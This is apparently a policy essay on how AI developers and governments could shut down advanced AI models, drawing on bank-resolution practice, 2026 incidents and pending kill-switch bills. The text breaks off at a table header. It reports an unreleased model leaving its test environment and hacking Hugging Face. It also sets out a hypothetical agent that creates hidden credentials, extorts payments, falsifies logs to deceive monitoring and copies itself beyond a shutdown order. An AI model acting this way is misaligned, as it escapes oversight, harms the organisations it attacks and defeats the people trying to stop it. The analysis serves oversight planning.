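Bank authorities plan for a firm to fail while its services keep running. With an advanced AI system, a government may instead want the developer to stay in business and the system to stop. But people also use "shutdown" to mean that an AI company runs out of money, that a developer withdraws a model from its customers (perhaps on a government's orders), or that somebody has to stop a model running outside its operator's control. Each of these three events happened in 2026, and each calls for different steps.

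### What has to stop

Developers store a trained AI model as weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, usually keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests to those servers over the internet.

To stop such a model completely, the developer has to refuse customers' requests and end the programs that run the model on every server, including those doing internal work for the developer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful systems run across many computers. Somebody must then account for every copy of the weights, including backups and copies on partners' systems. If the developer is still training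 the model, it also has to halt the training, which regularly saves partly finished copies.

The hardest part of shutting down a frontier AI system is dealing with copies of its weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, anyone with access to them could copy them all in about thirteen minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The copy would remain even if the original were then deleted.

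| | Company runs out of money | Developer withdraws a model | Model runs outside its operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| End access | Only if nobody buys the service | Yes | Yes, and cancel any accounts the model has obtained |
| Stop computation | Only if nobody buys the service | Only for customers, unless an order goes further | Yes, everywhere |
| Account for copies | Yes, because they are assets to sell | Copies on partners' platforms that serve customers | Yes, every copy |
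| Halt training | When the money for it runs out | Only if an order requires it | Yes, if more training could repeat the problem |
| Who decides | A bankruptcy court, on the company's proposal | The developer, or a government with power over it | Unclear if the operator can't or won't act |

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running and their subscriptions continued as before. It would wind down the platform only if no suitable bid arrived.

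Character.AI offered its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, so a buyer would not have to take on its debts, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney had agreed to make the opening bid for some of them. After the auction, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, including the AI models, at a little over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million, partly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. There is a backup bidder in case the main sale falls through. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them at the end of the month.

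Seven weeks after the filing, the models were therefore on course to keep running under a new owner. That suits the creditors, since a working service is worth more than an idle one. The transfer also resembles the weekend sale of a bank, in which customers move to the buyer, except that the accounts of under-18s will not transfer.

A bankruptcy sale is designed to get the best price, which makes it a poor way to decide whether a model should run at all. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. State attorneys general raised the same question in a filing on 20 November.

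A bankruptcy can also increase the number of copies. Jones reports that the models and training data were on offer for sale or licence, and a licensee that receives the weights has its own copy. The company did not specify in its announcement what Disney's licence covers, so it may not include any models. Even if there had been no buyer and the service had closed, the weights would have remained on a disk, and the creditors could have sold them later. Character.AI is much smaller than the frontier developers, but the frontier developers' creditors would have the same incentive to sell, and more valuable models.

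### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later the US government applied export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order barred all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

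The order left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models for all customers that day |
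| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access through its own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow |

In banking terms, the missing nationality check was an impediment. Anthropic could still obey the order, but without the check the effect was much broader than the wording required. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such controls.

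Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. Amazon researchers had reported the jailbreak after prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to an article on the models' return in Fortune (2026). Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

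The case shows that a co-operative developer can withdraw a model within hours when it controls access, but not that it could have stopped the model altogether. Anthropic evidently kept the weights, since it restored the service a day after the government lifted the controls. It probably also kept running the model internally, because it was developing the new filter and government researchers tested the safeguards. In its account, Anthropic mentions no instruction to halt training or track down copies.

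### Customers who depend on a model

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to an older one. Customers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, so they had little time to rebuild their work around it. The same order after a year of use would probably have done more damage. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday operations around the world and that organisations need to plan for one.

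Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day. A model handles 1,500 and the staff handle 500, though the staff could manage 800 in an emergency. If the model is unavailable for eighteen days, as Fable 5 was, the backlog grows by 1,200 claims a day and reaches 21,600. If the staff keep up the emergency pace after the model comes back, the insurer can process 2,300 claims a day and needs another 72 days to catch up. If the insurer had already tested an older model that could handle 1,200 claims a day, it would have had no backlog.

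A substitute is less useful if the order covers every model from the same developer. The insurer could turn to a competitor, but thousands of other businesses might do so on the same morning, and the competitor might not have enough computing power for them all.

This dependence may also make officials reluctant to act. A model that hospitals or utilities rely on could become a critical function, as payments are in banking. But an AI shutdown has to stop the service itself, so customers need an alternative. The problem also crosses borders. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments have become wary of Washington's apparent control over the American models they use, and that the State Department asked its diplomats to push back on talk of such control.

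### OpenAI's models outside their test environment

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident". Politico reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models were involved and acted autonomously. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), one was a version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had not yet released, and it was trying to complete its assigned task.

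The model had not been released, so withdrawing it from customers would have achieved nothing. DW makes the related point that the large developers' voluntary promise to show new models to the US authorities before release would not stop a model that is still in testing. To stop such a model, the operator has to notice what is happening, then end the computation and cancel any passwords or other credentials the model has acquired.

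The operator can shut down the model without outside help if the weights are only on the operator's own servers. Stopping those servers stops the model, even if it has been acting on outside systems. If someone, or the model itself, has copied the weights elsewhere, the operator needs help from whoever controls the other computers.

OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Axios reports that it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with another AI system watching for suspicious behaviour. An automatic procedure would save the time it takes to wake an engineer and explain the problem. But it might stop harmless work, and it would be useless against a model that could deceive the monitor.

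Shutting down AI models broadly in an emergency could hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to use an AI lab's model against the attack, but the model's safeguards interfered, according to Fortune (2026). The company switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An order covering every powerful model could have deprived Hugging Face of that model while it was responding to the attack.

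### Cutting power as a last resort

If a developer can't or won't stop a model, a government might try to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. The paper ranks cutting power last among six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

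| Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm using the model | The model hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the model from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The model has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
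| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to disconnect the data centre from the internet | Network companies and the landlord of a shared site | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal authority |
| Disconnect it from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the model uses computers abroad |

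Officials would turn to the last response only if the others failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why they might. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system is acting autonomously. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. People may also take too long to agree that the model is out of control. All four are very unlikely to happen at once by accident, but a capable and hostile system could try to cause them together by falsifying its records and by deceiving or threatening the people who could order a shutdown.

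### The scenario in which a power cut makes most sense

The Brown researchers focus on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In a much more serious emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Cutting the power probably would not work against a system that could move to other computers faster than anyone could detect it and issue an order.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model whose weights are not public. It adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent's servers are in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space. The developer's licence controls what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot stop the adapted agent.

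Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

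This scenario is invented and doesn't show how likely such an event is. It is useful because much of what goes wrong in it has an ordinary cause. The developer gave up operational control in a licence that it could have written differently. The firm relied on records that the agent could alter. Both weaknesses, like Wells Fargo's unmapped shared services, would have been easier to fix in advance.

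### How an order to cut the power could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail today, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the agent is difficult because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Many more sites could run the model than could have trained it, and they are smaller and less conspicuous. In the Brown example, officials would have to trace intrusions at hundreds of organisations back to particular servers in a shared building. Cutting power to the whole building would also shut down every other tenant's computers.

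Even at the right address, cutting grid power may not stop the system. Data centres have their own backup power so that an outage doesn't interrupt their customers. The Brown researchers cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to backup generators during a heatwave so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

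If a site has fuel for two days, the agent can keep operating for two days after the utility disconnects the site, and copying a one-terabyte model might take thirteen minutes. To stop the servers sooner, somebody would have to turn off the site's generators and batteries, which is much easier with the operator's help. Operators can plan to reduce their power use. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to use less electricity at the US campuses it develops directly when an emergency strains the grid. But the pledge doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping all computation, and it doesn't cover sites that other companies develop.

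Electricity law doesn't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). If the companies involved refuse to act, the Brown researchers think the realistic option is to go to court. Heatmap News adds that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court order took effect.

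The white paper makes a more convincing case that a shutdown would be delayed than that it would be impossible. Officials who believed that lives were at risk might act first and defend themselves in court afterwards, and a data centre's owner might well co-operate once it understood the danger. But neither can be relied on, and both are less likely when the harm is serious but still disputed. The paper also argues that current proposals, including the bills introduced in Congress since July, concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

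### Which obstacles preparation could remove

The 2026 cases and the Brown analysis point to the following obstacles.

| Obstacle | Removable in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't tell which users an order covers | Yes | It can build identity checks before an order arrives |
| Customers have no substitute for the model | Mostly | They can test alternatives, but one order may cover several models |
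| The developer can't stop a copy it has licensed to someone else | Yes, for new licences | The contract and the software can preserve its control; older licences need renegotiation |
| Nobody knows where all the authorised copies are running | Yes | Developers and their partners can keep records |
| The model has credentials that nobody knows about | Partly | Strict limits reduce the number, but stolen credentials appear on no list |
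| The model falsifies its operator's monitoring | Partly | Logs outside the model's reach help, but a capable model may find a way round them |
| People can't agree that a model is out of control | Partly | They can settle the criteria early, but the evidence may still be unclear |
| Backup power keeps the servers running | Yes, at known sites | The operator can prepare and test a complete power-off |
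| The law offers no fast way to compel a shutdown | Yes | Legislators can create one |
| A bankruptcy passes a model to a new owner without a safety review | Yes | The law can set conditions for the transfer |
| The model is running on computers abroad | Not by one country alone | Other governments would have to co-operate |
| The model can move faster than an order | No, once it has other computers to use | A quicker order helps only while the model is still in one place |
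| Other people already hold copies of the weights | No | A developer can't recall a copy that it doesn't control |

The last obstacle, copies outside the developer's control, already exists for every model whose weights are public. Thousands of people may have downloaded such a model, and ordering its developer to shut it down would not stop those copies. A closed model becomes just as hard to recall once somebody has stolen its weights. Better security and more caution about publishing weights can prevent such copies, but they no longer work once one copy has gotten out.

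## Laws and bills that would require shutdown capability in advance

No law in force in the US or the UK requires the developer of a frontier AI system to be able to shut it down on demand. Lawmakers in both countries proposed such a duty in 2026. The American bill is pending in Congress, and the British government has rejected the idea.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from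 it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue threshold protects small firms, but it would probably also exempt the mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, which adapted a licensed model and ran it on rented servers. The bill would probably cover the model's developer, but the developer had no way to stop the adapted model.

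The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer the law through the director of the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to answer requests or carry out tasks;
- end users' access;
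- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down". It also does not mention halting training or tracing copies of the weights, so a company might comply without being able to do either. When writing the rule, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version.

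The bill is weakest on how a company would show that its switch works. It does not require a drill, a certificate or an inspection before an emergency. The Secretary could investigate a company and demand documents, and might be able to write a testing duty into the rule. But the only check the bill requires comes after a shutdown order, when the company confirms that it has complied and officials verify this through an audit, operating data or a visit. The Bank of England, by contrast, tests whether a healthy bank can list its liabilities within 48 hours. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days, which could be up to three months after the binding rule.

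### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, having consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill lists four kinds of incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
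- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and, where practicable, warn users. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to petition a federal appeals court in Washington. If the order arrived at noon on a Monday and the company objected at noon on Wednesday, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order, and the bill does not provide for the court to suspend it either.

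This reverses the British rule for banks, under which an order to restructure normally takes effect only after any appeal is over. The difference makes sense because the Bank of England gives most of its orders to healthy firms, whereas an AI shutdown order would follow an incident. But a mistaken order could do most of its damage before a judge reviewed it. Anthropic's customers were without Fable 5 for eighteen days in June, well within the 60 days.

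A company that broke the law would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even a $2 million penalty would exceed its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $20 million penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue, which its managers might accept for a few days if they thought the order was wrong. Companies would have 30 days to correct minor violations.

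Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary could order a shutdown only after learning of one. In that time, a model that had begun copying itself could spread beyond the company's control.

The US House recorded the bill as H.R. 9917 and referred it to committee. In August, Lieu argued that Congress needed to pass it in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). There was no sign of a vote by early December. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

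### A British proposal aimed at data centres

The British proposal, an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, focused on data centres. Amendment NC12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it hosts.

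The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it had created a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Like Lieu's bill, the amendment would have let the government act before the worst harm occurred. The government would have had to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

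Sobel's amendment was much more specific than the American bill about preparation. The regulations would have had to set requirements for data centres that train or run AI systems, covering:

- the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- secure communication channels for the government's instructions;
- regular emergency exercises, to check that the data centre could receive an order and carry it out safely;
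- an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat, before the data centre could reopen.

Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence. The regulations could have allowed officials to close an operator's premises or turn off its systems if the Secretary of State reasonably believed that the operator was committing this offence or might be about to. As drafted, this power could have applied to a data centre that had not installed its shutdown equipment, even if there was no emergency. Closing a data centre for missing a drill would be hard to justify, but the threat of closure would have given operators a strong reason to prepare.

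Under the amendment, an operator could have applied to the High Court, which could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or ordered compensation, which Lieu's bill does not provide for. But the amendment attached this right to enforcement action against an operator suspected of an offence, and did not expressly extend it to the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed the order but thought it unjustified would probably have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which courts are often reluctant to second-guess ministers on national security.

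### Why the amendment failed

In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the campaign group ControlAI says it worked with Sobel on the proposal and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June. When MPs debated the bill on 16 June, they voted on three other amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and Sobel's amendment did not become part of the bill. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net".

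The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports its argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was sympathetic. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the co-operation of AI providers and the operators of the wider infrastructure.

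The amendment was about data centres in Britain, and an order could stop a model running in one of those. The government is right that Britain cannot stop a model running on servers in Virginia, but Britain would be in a poor position to ask other countries to shut down a model if it could not do so at home.

The government chose to build up its own capacity to respond. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed its own clause for the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a recurrence, with the details left to later regulations. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly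 seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such inspections could become a form of advance assessment, but that depends on the regulations, which have not yet been written.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November and that the Lords will take it up again on 7 December. The government opposes a shutdown power, so it is unlikely to become law. The bill would still require data centre operators and certain technology providers to report significant cyber incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours, whereas Lieu's bill allows 15 days.

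For now, British organisations have only advice on shutdown capability. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends that any organisation using AI agents be able to "pull the plug" on them quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### California's "full shutdown" duty

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a model that needed more than $100 million of computing power. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way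 to shut down any customer's models covered by the bill.

SB 1047 covered training, which Lieu's bill does not mention, and its shutdown duty began before the model existed. After objections from developers who publish their weights, the final text explicitly excluded copies outside the developer's control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting. That objection is about which models to cover, and it leaves open whether a shutdown duty makes sense for the models a law does cover.

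### The laws that did pass

California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The framework must explain how the developer would respond to such incidents, so it may describe a shutdown procedure, but the law does not require the developer to have one.

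New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also does not require a shutdown capability. The office that will oversee the act is inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, but the law does not give that office a bank supervisor's power to order changes.

The European Union's AI Act requires a kind of off switch, though mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must let the person overseeing such a system halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for most such systems. The duty concerns the particular application, so pressing the button on a recruitment tool would not stop the general-purpose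 model behind it.

Under separate rules, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce any serious risks to the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious and substantiated grounds for concern, require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market, although the developer could still run it internally or sell access elsewhere.

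The Commission may first hold talks with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This resembles the British procedure in which a bank proposes its own remedy before the Bank of England imposes one.

### Comparison with bank regulation

The table compares these laws and bills with the British regime for large banks.

| | Advance assessment | Orders to change before an emergency | Main deadlines | Appeal | Testing |
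|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banks | By the bank and the Bank of England | Yes, to a particular bank | Four months for a bank to propose a remedy | Specialist court, normally before an order takes effect | Timed tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Not required | General rules only | Rule within 90 days; incident reports within 15 days | To the Secretary within 48 hours and a court within 60 days; the order usually stands meanwhile | Only after an order |
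| Sobel's amendment (not adopted) | Not required | General rules, with power to close sites that break them | Left to regulations | High Court, against enforcement action | Regular exercises |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | By the developer, with a yearly outside audit | Only through a court | Capability in place before training | Ordinary courts | Developer's own procedures |
| SB 53 (in force) | By the developer | No | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Ordinary courts | No shutdown test |
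| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | By the developer | No | Incident reports within 72 hours | Ordinary courts | No shutdown test |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | By the developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Yes, if an evaluation raises serious concern | Set case by case | EU courts | Model tests, but no shutdown drill |

Sobel's amendment has the best provisions for testing, and the EU has the strongest powers over an individual developer, but no law or bill combines the two. The American bill would require a shutdown switch and authorize its use, but would do little to check whether the switch works.

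These measures also differ in what they could make a company change.

| | Duty to be able to shut down a frontier model | Power over the company's operations | Power over its legal entities or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Shutdown systems | No |
| Sobel's amendment | Yes, for data centres | Equipment, communications and drills | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Shutdown systems and safety procedures | No |
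| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No; "stop" button for high-risk systems only | Measures to reduce a serious risk | Not expressly |

The last column shows where AI law is furthest from section 3A of the British Banking Act, which allows the Bank of England to order a healthy bank to move its critical functions into a separate company. The Commission could perhaps require a developer to build a shutdown procedure as a way of reducing risk. Its legal basis would be much weaker if it ordered the developer to put a model's weights in a separate subsidiary, because the AI Act does not mention such changes.

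### Who should hold the power

Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, October 2026) that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The texts of the laws and bills support much of this criticism.

Lieu's bill would give a great deal of power to one decision-maker, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult two other officials but would not need either to agree. US law is more cautious about banks, since the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must agree before they can restrict a bank's growth. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

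The bill is vaguer about what an order would turn off. An order to "shut down" a model might cover only the public service, or also the developer's internal use and the copies on partners' platforms. Closing a shared data centre under Sobel's amendment would create a different problem by affecting the other tenants too.

The conditions for an order are too broad because a model that hid a trivial action from its monitor would have caused a covered incident, even if nobody was harmed. Only the requirement of proportionality would then restrain the Secretary from issuing an order. The conditions are also too narrow, because a model that had just become able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify until an incident had occurred.

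The bill may not clearly cover either of the events its sponsors cite to justify it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the government's awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The Anthropic dispute concerned a way around a model's safeguards, which does not fit easily into any of the four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. A model that has escaped is arguably no longer in a test, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that while the attack continued.

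The bill's sponsors and supporters made their case in July, before Frazier's article appeared, but their arguments answer some of his points. Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and the bill's graduated measures are meant to match the response to the incident. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees companies can stop their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared this ability to a car's brakes, which make it safe to drive fast, and predicted that developers with good controls would win customers. Some customers may prefer such developers, but the bill is needed only if that preference isn't enough to make every developer prepare.

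A stronger reply is that the US government already has a kill switch. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the export order against Anthropic revealed an enormous power over frontier AI with no coherent standard for using it. Lieu's bill would improve on that order because it requires a finding, a proportionate response and a route to court. But it would not repeal the export powers, so officials could still use them when they could not show that an incident had occurred.

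Other critics worry about the switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that mandatory switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. That is an exaggeration, but a system that can disable a model used by hospitals and power companies would be an attractive target for a hostile government or a blackmailer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that even a legitimate order could interrupt businesses that rely on a model. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule, but no one is required to secure the switch against misuse or check that customers have a substitute.

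Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Those voters could still disagree about whether a cabinet secretary, an independent regulator or a court should control it.

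## Applying structural requirements to AI developers

Lawmakers have focused on who may order an AI shutdown. A bank regulator would first check whether each firm could carry out such an order, and would make it remove any obstacles. Several writers have begun applying parts of this approach to AI.

### Living wills for AI companies

The most direct application of the banking approach to AI is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan by the US think tank New Consensus for AI companies that run out of money. A new agency, FDIC-Tech, would take over a failing developer as the FDIC takes over a bank, wipe out its shareholders and keep its services running. The company would then become a non-profit utility or research institute. Developers would have to plan for this conversion instead of writing a living will for their own liquidation. They would keep detailed technical documentation, deposit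 their code with a third party and prepare to keep customers connected to the model. Industry fees would fund the scheme, and riskier companies would pay more.

This is a living will for the company, and it could interfere with shutting down the model. FDIC-Tech could forbid a failing developer to delete its weights and override contractual "kill switches". Keeping a locked copy of the weights is compatible with a shutdown, since a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it. But an agency whose job is to keep a service going would be a poor choice to decide whether to shut that service down.

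*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation more broadly and lists living wills among the banking tools whose AI counterparts are underdeveloped. Mehta is mainly concerned with dangers that build up across several developers, such as a jailbreak that works on all their models. Under Mehta's proposal, the largest developers would become "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and face stricter requirements, as global banks do.

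*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar argument, drawing on nuclear safety, pandemic planning and critical infrastructure instead of banking. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm. Even 99% reliable prevention cannot guarantee containment, and when it fails, developers, cloud companies and governments may have to work out a joint response during the emergency. Each of them prepares too little because it bears the cost of preparing while everyone shares the benefit, which is much the same reason banks neglect their own resolvability.

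Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each one, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Suppose a developer expected a cloud company to stop its model within an hour, while the cloud company intended to wait for a court order. The authority would notice the mismatch when it compared their plans. It could suggest an improvement, but it would not have the Bank of England's power to order one.

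Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. In banking, even sound plans can go unused, as Credit Suisse's did. Zhang (2026), writing in the Iowa Law Review, observes that "nobody seemed to bother" with living wills or orderly resolution during the American panic of March 2023. An AI authority should therefore give more weight to a developer's ability to act when a shutdown is needed than to its written plans.

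### Seven requirements and their banking counterparts

No published proposal combines all the requirements in the table, so many of the details have to come from banking.

| Requirement for an AI developer | Banking counterpart | Has anyone proposed it for AI? |
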